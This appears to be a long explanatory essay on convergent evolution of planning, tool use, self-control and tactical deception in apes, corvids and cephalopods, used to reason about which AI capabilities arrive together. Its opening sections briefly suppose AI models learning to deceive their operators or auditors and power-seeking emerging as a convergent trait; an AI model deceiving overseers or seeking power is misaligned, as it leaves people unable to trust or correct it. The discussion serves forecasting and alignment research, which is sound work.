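# What convergent evolution of intelligence suggests about which AI capabilities arrive together

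## Why look to evolution to learn which AI capabilities arrive together?

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Birds, bats and insects, for example, each evolved wings independently. Some researchers who study animal minds, including the psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, think that intelligence has a similar history. Emery and Clayton proposed that crows and apes share a set of cognitive tools. Apes, crows and cuttlefish descend from lineages that separated hundreds of millions of years ago, yet experimenters have credited them with overlapping abilities, including planning, tool use, waiting for a better reward and deceiving others.

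If the same abilities keep turning up in the same animals, they may form a bundle, a set that tends to occur together in a species or, by extension, in an AI model. Such bundles matter for forecasting AI. Suppose the ability to deceive comes with general competence. Then anyone who predicts that AI models will soon be able to run a company's accounts should also predict that they will be able to deceive the company, whether or not anyone trained them to. If deception has causes of its own, forecasters have to estimate it separately. *Contingency*, an essay on what AI researchers can borrow from evolutionary biology, describes a version of this worry as a key concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The concern is that dangerous features such as power-seeking are convergent, so that very different systems would all tend to acquire them.

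It is hard to tell from AI models alone which capabilities arrive together. Most leading models have similar designs and were trained on much of the same human writing, so if two of them deceive, that shared background may explain both cases. Animals offer cases with much less in common.

### Separate origins and shared ancestors

Sharks and dolphins have nearly the same outline, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from four-legged land mammals that returned to the sea. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) propose using such cases as a guide to AI. They attribute the resemblance to hydrodynamics, since both animals needed to move fast and save energy in water. They add that an alien scientist who knew nothing of our physics could probably work out a fair amount of it from resemblances like this one.

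Cattle, deer and sheep all have hooves too, but they inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists call such similarity homology. Kulveit and Hadshar use hooves to show how little follows from a trait's being common. The spread of hooves shows that they do their owners no great harm, which is a long way from showing that circumstances push animals towards them. (Hooves probably arose more than once among mammals as a whole, so the example works best inside a single group such as the ruminants.)

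To learn how reliably certain circumstances produce a certain trait, we have to count how many times the trait evolved separately. Two hundred species that inherited their hooves from one ancestor count as one case. Biologists apply the same reasoning to the question of whether life would turn out alike if its history ran again. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argued that repeated evolution now challenges the classical answer, which was no, and pointed to similar traits that arose in distinct groups through separate mutations in the same genes.

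Convergence still has preconditions. Sharks and dolphins both have backbones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on what AI systems learn, points out that squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone and look nothing like sharks or dolphins.

Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, date the split between the crow and mammal lineages to about 320 million years ago, and the split between cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and vertebrates to over 550 million. Even with splits this old, a common ancestor may already have had an ability, and Pendleton and Clayton allow that some basic operations of memory may be inherited this way. They reserve the term "convergent evolution" for cases where similar circumstances drove the similarity, so they doubt that cuttlefish, which live mostly alone, count as convergent with crows and apes. The definition above is wider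 and requires only that the ability arose separately, whatever the cause.

### The abilities in question

Planning means acting now for a need that will arise later. In an experiment Pendleton and Clayton describe, eight scrub-jays learned that one of two rooms offered no breakfast. One evening, when they unexpectedly received food they could hide, they stored an average of about 16 items in that room and about 5 in the other. Tool use means handling a separate object to reach a goal, as when New Caledonian crows choose a tool for a task they will face later in a different setting.

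Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another individual sees, knows or believes. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) notes that great apes anticipate where someone with a false belief about an object's location will search for it.

Tactical deception, a concept from the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, means using normal behaviour in a particular situation in a way that misleads another individual and benefits the deceiver. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, give the example of a raven that appears to hide food in front of onlookers while keeping it in its beak. A harmless snake with a venomous snake's colours does not qualify, because it misleads through its appearance rather than its behaviour.

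Tactical deception does not require theory of mind. An animal can learn from experience that others leave food alone when it is out of their line of gaze, and exploit this, without any idea that they see or know things. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, describes how the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell separated misleading appearances, fixed reactions to a trigger, tricks learned through reward, and acts performed in order to deceive. Tactical deception includes the last two, so observing it does not establish what the deceiver understood.

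Researchers often confuse self-control with motor inhibition. Self-control is declining a smaller immediate reward for a better later one. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) says a test of self-control must offer at least two known options, one of which the subject prefers when all else is equal, and must attach a cost, usually a delay, to the preferred option. Cuttlefish meet that standard when they wait for better prey, and in one experiment individuals waited roughly 50 to 130 seconds.

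Motor inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic movement, is simpler because there is no lesser reward to turn down. The usual test is the cylinder task. An animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then meets a transparent one and has to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Motor inhibition and tolerance of delay can even be negatively related. *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* found that dogs that tolerated longer delays made more errors on motor inhibition.

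A single act can draw on several of these abilities, which is part of why a bundle is plausible. Osvath and Karvonen watched a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who threw pieces of concrete at visitors. When he began with an aggressive display, the guide backed the group away. A little over three hours later the group returned, and he walked towards them calmly with two pieces in his hand, stopped to bite into an apple, and threw once they were within range. He later began hiding his projectiles in advance, some under heaps of hay he had carried out for the purpose. This looks like planning, restraint and deception together, though it comes from one animal, and his intentions are inferred from his movements.

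### Being able to and tending to

The same chimpanzee illustrates the difference between capability and propensity, which is easy to miss when forecasting AI. Capability is what a system can do when prompted or motivated, and propensity is how often it does it when it has the choice. Osvath and Karvonen kept checking the chimpanzee's island for 114 days after the zoo's main season opened, and he engaged in projectile-related behaviour on two days of that season, though he had presumably not lost the skill.

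Research on self-control has not always separated a capacity from the behavior it produces. Beran recounts that psychologists once defined self-control by the choices an animal made, and more recently came to discuss it as a capacity behind those choices. The same distinction applies to deception in AI. A model that can mislead an auditor on request might never do so unasked, while a weaker model might try often and do it badly. If deception does come with competence, it is mainly the ability to deceive that does, and how often models use that ability has to be measured separately.

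### Three meanings of "together"

For example, nearly every human adult can walk and talk, so both abilities are present in the same lineage. Good walkers are not noticeably better talkers, so how well people do one does not correlate with how well they do the other. Toddlers generally take steps before they speak in sentences, so the abilities appear in a certain order.

Each pattern would support a different forecast. If planning and deception occur in the same lineages, an AI model that plans well may develop deception at some point. If they correlate in degree, each gain in planning should bring some gain in deception. If planning regularly comes first, it can serve as a warning of deception. Order is the hardest of these to establish in animals, because behaviour seldom leaves fossils. Biologists have to map the abilities of living species onto an evolutionary tree and infer the abilities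 of their ancestors, a use of such trees that *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* describes.

### Measuring a bundle

Claims about degree depend on a few statistical ideas, which a small invented example can illustrate. In it, five species from two families take three tests, each scored out of ten.

| Species | Family | Planning | Tool use | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
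| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from -1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise in perfect step). In the table, planning and waiting correlate at 0.94, and tool use correlates with each of them at 0.88. When all the correlations are positive, a researcher can ask how much of the variation a single underlying dimension accounts for. Such a dimension is a general factor if it accounts for much of the variation across many different tests. Here, the best single dimension accounts for 93 per cent. A test's loading measures how strongly it is associated with that dimension, also from -1 to 1. The loadings are 0.97 for planning and waiting and 0.95 for tool use.

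Real figures are lower. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that one factor accounts for about half of the variation in human test scores and 38 to 43 per cent in several experiments on mice. These figures come from comparing individuals within one species, and the same factor may not appear when researchers compare different species.

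The choice of tests also affects whether a general factor appears. Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons up to four tasks, covering learned associations, memory, flexibility and reaction time. When they analyzed all the tasks together, they found two dimensions, neither of which had positive loadings for every measure. When they left out reaction time, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first dimension, so the pigeons appeared to have something like a general factor.

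Another problem with the invented table is that the correlation between any two tests is exactly zero within families. A plans better than C but is no better with tools, and D waits longer than E but ties with it on every other test. The whole correlation comes from the difference between Family 1 and Family 2, which might go back to one ancestor.

Ordinary statistics treat the five rows as independent evidence, but they are not independent because some of the species are close relatives. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods can Provide Important Insights*, a paper on animal toxins, explains that shared ancestry alone should make close relatives resemble each other. A phylogenetic correction adjusts for this by weighing each difference between species against the time the two sides have had to diverge. If the two families separated ten times as long ago as the species within them, a standard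 correction cuts the correlation between planning and waiting from 0.94 to 0.40, and the other two correlations from 0.88 to 0.27.

### Four possible reasons for a bundle

When abilities do occur together, they may share a process, meaning they use the same mental machinery, so a change that improves it improves them all. They may share a pressure, meaning the same circumstances reward all of them, as life in a group might reward both keeping track of rivals and misleading them. Common inheritance is another possible reason, where descendants keep the whole set of abilities that one ancestor had. Or the pattern may come from biased measurement, where the researchers' choice of tests, species or individual animals makes abilities appear to occur together when they don't.

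These reasons have different consequences for AI. If one process underlies both competence and deception, and AI models have something like it, then more competent models should be better deceivers, even where nobody gains from the deceit. If the two arrive together because the same pressures favor both, a forecaster should look at what gets rewarded in training and use. Even pressures that look harmless can favor deception. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* presents a mathematical model in which deception spreads because there are cooperative partners to exploit. If the capabilities occur together only because they were inherited from one common ancestor, the pattern gives almost no guidance about a new kind of mind. It gives no guidance if it is an artifact of how the capabilities were measured.

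Tests of animal cognition may be biased. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and concluded that common tests of inhibitory control often lack validity (they may not measure what researchers intend) and reliability (they may not give the same result twice). Barton and Barrett object to the concepts being tested. They argue that researchers take abilities such as planning and theory of mind from human psychology, look for them in other species, and try to control for differences in bodies and senses, even though those differences are part of how each animal thinks.

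*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) goes further and argues that there is no general bundle of abilities to explain. It holds that tool use, perspective-taking and cooperation evolve independently under specific pressures, and that many species excel in one domain but do poorly in others.

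## Do crows, ravens and parrots have the same abilities as apes?

Emery and Clayton (2004) made the best-known argument that one set of abilities evolved twice. In *The Mentality of Crows*, they argued that apes and corvids (the family of crows, ravens, rooks, jackdaws, magpies and jays) share four mental tools. The first is causal reasoning, which is working out why one thing makes another happen. The second is flexibility, which is revising what one has learned or applying it to a new case. The third is imagination, which is picturing something that one is not currently sensing, and the fourth is prospection, which is picturing what may happen in the future.

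Emery and Clayton drew their examples from several birds. A captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, which suggested causal reasoning. Scrub-jays showed flexibility with peanuts and their preferred food, crickets. They learned only after hiding them that crickets spoil sooner than they had expected, and when they came back, they searched for the peanuts. Ravens seemed to imagine how to reach meat hanging from a perch on a string. On the first trial, some of them pulled up a length of string, held it down with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. The best evidence of prospection was that scrub-jays moved hidden food to a new place if another jay had watched them hide it.

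These examples come from three species, and Emery and Clayton did not show that any one of them has all four cognitive tools. Species in the crow family may have all four together, or each may have only some of them.

### What exactly evolved twice?

Five years later, in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009) returned to the claim and conceded that intelligence might belong to only a few corvid species. They also asked what it would mean for two minds to converge. Wings that evolved separately, for instance, do the same job with different parts. A bat's wing stretches over four long fingers, while that of a pterosaur, an extinct flying reptile, stretched over one. Seed and colleagues drew on David Marr's work on vision to distinguish three levels at which minds could be alike: which problems an animal can solve, how it represents and processes them, and which brain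 structures it uses.

Their experiments with rooks show how far apart the first two levels can be. Each rook had to pull food out of a tube with two traps. If the rook pulled one way, the food fell into a sealed trap, but if it pulled the other way, the food passed safely over or through the second trap. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the sealed trap in 30 to 140 trials, solving a problem that chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys can also solve.

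A rook could have managed this just by avoiding the black disc at the bottom of the sealed trap. Seed and colleagues therefore built two new tubes, each containing only the two kinds of trap that had been harmless before. They plugged both ends of one tube, so the food could only come out through the bottom. They laid the other tube flat on the shelf, so the food could only come out at the end. The black disc now marked the wrong direction in one tube and the right direction in the other. One rook solved both, and the other six performed at chance. The researchers gave a similar test to eight chimpanzees, and one solved both.

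Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows performed very similarly here, mostly in that few individuals of either species got beyond the original puzzle. There is some better evidence that the animals did more than memorise a marking. Chimpanzees with experience of the puzzle quickly solved a new one of a different size, shape, colour and material, while inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it in 150 trials. New Caledonian crows also applied their solution to a very different version.

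Rooks and chimpanzees cooperate differently. Eight rooks learned, without training, to pull one end of a rope while a partner pulled the other. But when the partner arrived late, the rooks pulled anyway, whereas chimpanzees waited.

### Tools in captivity and in the wild

New Caledonian crows make two kinds of tools in the wild. They trim twigs into hooks and cut strips with stepped edges from the leaves of pandanus trees. Young crows develop tool use even if nobody demonstrates it, according to *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on young birds. An inherited inclination to handle sticks may therefore explain much of their skill, and some primate researchers have argued that the crows are specialists and that we can learn little about general intelligence from their tool use.

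Rooks are harder to explain this way. They use no tools in the wild, but in captivity they have used and modified tools, and they have solved a version of the task in Aesop's fable of the crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. Seed and colleagues suggest that corvids seldom need tools because their beaks can do much of what an ape needs a tool for, such as digging and cracking nuts. If so, a list of the species that use tools in nature will leave out some that are capable of it.

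Other experiments tested whether crows can put several steps together. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven captive crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. They warned that a crow could produce such a sequence in several ways, some of which involve no planning. A later experiment made the problem harder by placing its parts out of sight of one another. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, the crow had to take a tool to the right apparatus, use it to get a second tool, and use that one to get food. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* reports that one crow got 20 out of 20 trials right and another got 16. These birds apparently remembered where things were and decided what to do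 before they set off.

### Ravens take a test built for apes

Most of these experiments test one skill at a time, and researchers often choose a species because they expect it to have that skill. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, instead gave ravens a whole set of tests that other researchers had built to compare children with chimpanzees and orangutans. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one dropped out in the second round.

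The ravens were given nine tasks about the physical world and six about the social world. In one task, an experimenter hid a peanut in one of two cups and shook only the empty one. A raven that heard no rattle could infer that the peanut was in the other cup. In another, a person tried and failed to take the lid off one of two cups, and the raven had to work out from this where the food was. The ravens answered by pecking at a cup or pointing at it with their beaks.

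The young ravens did about as well as the apes in judging quantities, learning from others and reading intentions. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks, such as tracking food under cups that the experimenter moved around. The spatial result is odd because ravens live partly on food they have hidden. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

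This is the broadest direct comparison between a corvid and apes, and it makes it harder to dismiss corvids as a collection of specialists. But it didn't test planning or deception. Its "theory of mind" score came from two tasks, following a person's gaze and reading their intentions, and Pika and colleagues say that following a gaze is not theory of mind.

### Saving a tool for later

Critics of earlier research on planning in corvids reasonably objected that jays hide food by nature, so a jay that stores breakfast in the right room might be using a skill that works only for hiding food. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore tested ravens on using a tool and trading with humans, neither of which ravens normally do.

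Kabadayi and Osvath tested five ravens, four in each task. In the tool task, the birds learned that a certain stone opened a box with food in it. In the trading task, they learned to exchange a bottle cap for food. The experimenters then took away the box or the trading partner. An hour later, in another place, they offered the raven a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The raven could use the object it chose only after a delay. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat at once. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object, calculated from Kabadayi and Osvath's counts for each bird.

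| Delay before use | Treat on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Ravens choosing at random would have picked the useful object 25 per cent of the time without the treat and 20 per cent with it. When the tray held the treat but no useful object, the ravens took the treat every time, which shows that they wanted it. They were more willing to give it up when the bigger reward was coming soon, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as a sign that the birds were considering when the reward would come. All the ravens chose the useful object the first time they faced each task, before they could have formed a habit. In the trading task they did better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees had done in similar experiments.

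Planning and self-control, two of the abilities in the supposed bundle, are hard to separate here because a raven that could not resist the treat would also have failed the planning test. Osvath said in a statement from Lund University that such tasks need "a collection of cognitive abilities working in concert", including inhibition and several forms of memory. If self-control is part of planning, we should expect any species that plans well to have some self-control too.

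### Could simple learning explain the planning?

The ravens had plenty of practice before the tests, including 35 exchanges of bottle caps for food. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) asked whether that practice was enough to explain the results. Associative learning is learning which things and actions go with which outcomes. Lind simulated the raven experiments, and a similar one on bonobos and orangutans, with a model that learns this way and cannot imagine the future.

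The model keeps two kinds of memory. One, v, is the value of doing a certain thing in a certain situation. The other, w, is the value of the situation itself. After each action, both values move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

change in v = a × (u + w′ − v)

change in w = a × (u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of what came next, which food has but a stone does not, w′ is its learned value, and a is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. If the food in the box is worth 6, the learned value of the box rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time the simulated raven uses the stone and gets the food. After ten rewards it is about 5.4. Picking up the stone leads to the box, so that action gains learned value too.

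The model chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it usually picks the action with the higher value. Once the stone is worth 6 and the small treat is worth 2, it takes the stone about 55 times as often as the treat (e⁶ divided by e²). It does this only because it has learned that the stone is worth more, though the behavior looks like self-control.

Lind ran the simulation for 500 subjects per experiment. Like the real ravens, the simulated birds did well at first, did worse when the treat appeared alongside a delay, and were almost perfect once the delay was removed. The model also did better on the raven experiments than on the ape experiment, as the real animals had, because the ravens had more practice and the apes had no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. However, the simulated birds chose the stone less often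 than the real ravens did. A simpler version without w failed completely because it could not learn to value an object that leads to food only later.

Choosing correctly on the first trial is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the stone was already valuable to the ravens when testing began. In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi had defined flexible planning behaviorally, as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area for which evolution has not specially prepared it. Lind points out that his model meets this definition. The two sides largely agree about what ravens can do, but disagree about the mental processes involved.

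Lind's account still needs to explain why monkeys, which can also learn by association, do not solve such tasks, according to Kabadayi and Osvath. Lind generally holds that species may learn in the same way but differ in curiosity, attention and motivation. This could explain the monkeys' results but is hard to test after the fact. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a more demanding experiment. The crows saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that suited the particular apparatus they had seen. A single stored value for each tool would not produce this match, although a learned pairing of tool and apparatus might.

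The finding that scrub-jays stored breakfast in the right room has had less support. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review, notes that a similar experiment on Canada jays did not reproduce the result.

If Lind is right, planning and self-control should still occur together, because one learning process produces both. But that process is very widespread among animals, so ravens and apes may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Their planning would then be much weaker evidence that the same set of abilities evolved together twice.

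### Hiding food from thieves

The main evidence of deception in birds comes from how they protect hidden food. Corvids watch one another hide food, remember the place and steal from it later. In an experiment that Emery and Clayton describe, hand-raised scrub-jays hid food either alone or in front of another jay, and could later recover it alone. Jays that had stolen from others moved their food to new places, but only if another jay had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not do this.

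Since every jay was alone when it came back, it had to remember whether another bird had watched it. Emery and Clayton think the former thieves used their own experience to predict what a thief would do. Some of the birds' other precautions, such as hiding food behind a barrier, have a simpler explanation. A bird may just feel free to hide food when it cannot see anyone. But scrub-jays also prefer a dark spot to a bright one when a rival can see both.

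Seed and colleagues report further experiments that rule out some simple explanations. Scrub-jays treated a new bird as ignorant of the hiding place, even when that bird had watched them hide something else. They would not do this if they simply treated food as unsafe once any onlooker had been near it. Chimpanzees also distinguish between a rival that saw the food and one that did not. Ravens hurry to recover food if a dominant raven saw them hide it, and take longer if something blocked that raven's view.

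Moving food in private mostly keeps a rival from using what the rival knows, but other tricks fit the definition of tactical deception more closely. Ravens lead rivals away from boxes that contain food, as chimpanzees do, and some corvids make false stores that hold a stone or nothing at all. These behaviours show that corvids respond to what particular rivals have seen, but not that they have theory of mind.

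Ravens come closest to having the full set of these abilities in one species. They plan or do something very like it, wait for a better reward, can learn to use tools, and mislead rivals. Bugnyar (2023), in *Why are ravens smart?*, suggests that their social life may be the reason. His team has followed about 650 ravens at a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps. Ravens without a territory can spend years in feeding groups whose members come and go. These groups still have a strict ranking, and the birds form bonds and help each other in fights. Bugnyar estimates that a raven at the park can keep track of the ranks of at least 200 others.

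This would be a shared-pressure explanation, because apes also have to keep track of rivals and allies. One difficulty is that, unlike in primates, brain size in birds does not clearly rise with group size. Seed and colleagues suggest that long partnerships between mates may matter more.

### What young corvids can tell us

As a raven grows up, it seems to become able to keep track of objects before it can keep track of what others can see. Miller and colleagues combined the results of several studies on ravens. At about 54 days old, ravens can find an object that someone has completely hidden, and they begin to store food properly at around the same age. At about 60 days they look up when a person looks up, and at about 110 days they can work out where an object must be after someone has moved it out of sight. They do not follow a gaze around a barrier until about six months, which is also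 when they start to hide food behind barriers.

There is no such timetable for planning, self-control or theory of mind, all of which Miller and colleagues list among the major gaps in the research. They found 47 relevant papers from the past 20 years, with a median sample of 12 birds. The papers covered only 16 of the 139 corvid species, and 45 per cent were about common ravens, so claims about "corvids" are often based on a few hand-raised ravens.

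The review also describes a misleading test of restraint. Researchers have often hidden food repeatedly in one place and then, in full view, in another. They take an animal's return to the first place as a failure of restraint. Fourteen New Caledonian crows all failed at first. Training in restraint did not help them, but training them to follow a human hand did, so they may have failed because they were bad at watching hands.

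### Parrots and dolphins

Another team gave four parrot species the same tests as the ravens, and the parrots performed at chance in all six areas. Pika and colleagues doubt that parrots are so much less capable than ravens. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, whereas the parrots' testers were four strangers and ten familiar people who had not raised them. Parrots also have large brains and a reputation for cleverness, and some reach the highest stage on tests of tracking hidden objects, as apes and most of the corvids tested do.

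Researchers have hardly begun to test planning in parrots. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a 2022 review, reports that no one had yet tested whether parrots can imagine a future situation. The closest experiment let Goffin's cockatoos use a stick to get five rewards one after another. Six of the eight birds held on to the stick between rewards, which involves looking ahead by a few moments.

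There is even less to compare for dolphins. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, list deception, social learning, innovation and unusually good memory among the traits that earlier authors had attributed to corvids, parrots, dolphins and apes alike. But they treat the similarity as a working hypothesis because studies used different methods and some skills are better documented in some species than in others.

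Counting four separate origins of the bundle would therefore be a mistake. Corvids and parrots last shared an ancestor about 96 million years ago, far more recently than birds and mammals did. The brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes corvids, have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. Parrots and songbirds may have inherited some of that advantage from their common ancestor.

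### How separate are the two kinds of brain?

Emery and Clayton concluded that crows and apes had evolved similar minds with different brains. A mammal's cortex has layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. Both develop from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain.

Crow and monkey brains are different but can have similar memory limits. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, showed two carrion crows a set of coloured squares, hid the squares briefly, and showed them again with one colour changed. The crows had to peck the changed square. They could remember about four squares, roughly as many as monkeys in a nearly identical test, while estimates for pigeons in other tests are one or two. Planning depends on this kind of memory, so the memory could plausibly be a shared process behind several abilities.

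In 2025 *Science* published three studies that compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals both have circuits that carry visual and auditory signals through the pallium in a series of steps. The researchers found that the neurons for corresponding steps form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, and concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

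Birds and mammals share some types of neuron. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al.) compared chickens with mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, were the same across the groups. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, had diverged in much of the pallium, though some in the chicken still resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker et al.) examined enhancers, stretches of DNA that act as switches for genes. The enhancers in inhibitory neurons were very similar in birds and mammals. Those in excitatory neurons varied in how similar they were, and the closest match was again with the deep layers of the cortex.

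Crows and apes therefore seem to have evolved separate circuits out of partly inherited components. Chickens and mice have these components too, so they are not enough to make an animal plan or deceive, though they may be necessary. Osvath and colleagues distinguish cases in which similar pressures alone produce similar minds from cases in which inherited structures make the result possible. If the bundle of abilities needs the kind of neurons that birds and mammals share, its evolution in both groups is weaker evidence about what to expect from a mind without them.

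## Do octopuses and cuttlefish have the same abilities without the same social life?

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have no pallium, so studying them can help test whether these abilities need the brain parts that birds and mammals share. An octopus has up to 500 million nerve cells, about as many as some corvids, but most of them are outside its brain, which forms a ring around the oesophagus. Lane and Clayton (2025), in *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods*, put the number outside the brain at 350 million and note that an octopus can extend an arm towards a goal without relying on its central brain.

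Cephalopods also live very differently from crows and apes. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues report in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that most live for between six months and two years and never care for their young. Octopuses are mostly solitary, and squid often swim in schools whose members do not seem to know one another. The larger Pacific striped octopus is one exception, as mates have shared dens and food. If apes and ravens owe their abilities to long lives spent among familiar rivals and allies, most cephalopods should lack those abilities.

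### Waiting for a better meal

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), the behavioural ecologist Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported giving six common cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*.

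The cuttlefish could see two pieces of food, each in its own transparent chamber. They had learned that a chamber marked with a circle opened at once, one with a triangle opened after a delay, and one with a square never opened (Smithsonian magazine, *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control*). In the test, the circle marked raw prawn, which the cuttlefish liked moderately, and the triangle marked a live grass shrimp, their favourite. If a cuttlefish went for the prawn, the experimenters immediately took the shrimp away (ScienceAlert, *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children*). The first delay was 10 seconds, and the experimenters added another 10 each time the animal waited successfully.

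All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, and the longest delay each tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Some turned away from the prawn while they waited, as chimpanzees, parrots and dogs have done in similar tests. In a control condition, the cuttlefish could see the shrimp behind the square but never get it. They took the prawn instead, so they had not simply learned to ignore prawn or to wait whenever they saw a shrimp.

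As with the ravens' planning, simple learning may explain some of this, because the cuttlefish had already learned what each symbol led to.

The same six animals then took a test of reversal learning. The experimenters placed a dark grey marker and a white one at random spots in the tank and rewarded the cuttlefish for approaching one of the colours. Once the animals had learned this, the experimenters rewarded the other colour instead. The cuttlefish that had waited longest for shrimp were quicker to learn both the first rule and the reversed one.

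With only six animals, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment could detect only a very strong link. An observed correlation of 0.9, for example, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.99. The result is reasonable evidence that patience and learning go together among individual cuttlefish, but we can't tell how closely.

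We also can't tell why the more patient cuttlefish learned faster. Learning the reversed rule takes some restraint, since the animal has to give up a marker that used to bring food. But restraint can't be the whole explanation, because the patient cuttlefish also learned the first rule faster, when they had nothing to give up. Some of the animals may just have been healthier or calmer in captivity. Even a strong link between self-control and learning in individual cuttlefish would not show that species with more self-control also learn better.

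It is also unclear why a cuttlefish would need patience. Waiting is thought to help people maintain social bonds, and animals that make tools have to put off hunting while they make them. Cuttlefish neither maintain social bonds nor make tools, as the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-learning cuttlefish pass snacking test* points out. Schnell suggests there that their self-control is a by-product of camouflage. Cuttlefish spend most of their time sitting still and hidden, and striking at prey exposes them to nearby predators, so they may do better to wait for a good meal. This is speculation, but if it is right, the same ability evolved under quite different pressures in cuttlefish and in apes.

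### Remembering what, where and when

Cuttlefish can also remember particular meals. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (Schnell, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the animals learned that prawn became available again one hour after a meal and shrimp only after three. In the test, the researchers moved both feeding places every day and marked them with identical signs. To choose correctly, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where each food had been that day, and how long ago it had eaten. The correct choice was the prawn's place after one hour and the shrimp's place after three. The researchers put the food in the water only after the animal had chosen, so it could not find the food by sight or smell.

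Six young adult cuttlefish and six old ones passed by choosing correctly in at least eight of ten consecutive trials. The old ones reached this standard faster, although they died of old age an average of only 26 days after finishing the tasks. In humans, memory for specific events usually declines with age. Researchers call it "episodic-like" in animals because they cannot tell whether the animal has any experience of reliving the event.

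Octopuses may keep track of time differently from cuttlefish. Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023), in *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, describe research suggesting that octopuses remember the order of events rather than how long ago they happened. A result from one cephalopod species may therefore not hold for another.

In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) tested whether cuttlefish also remember how they perceived something. They showed nine cuttlefish a crab in a glass tube or poured crab-scented water into the tank. The animals learned to approach a panel with a cross if they had seen the crab and a panel with an arrow if they had smelt it. All nine chose correctly after an hour's delay, and most did after three hours. But when the researchers used a shrimp instead, the cuttlefish performed at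 chance, so they had probably learned a rule specific to crabs rather than a general distinction between seeing and smelling.

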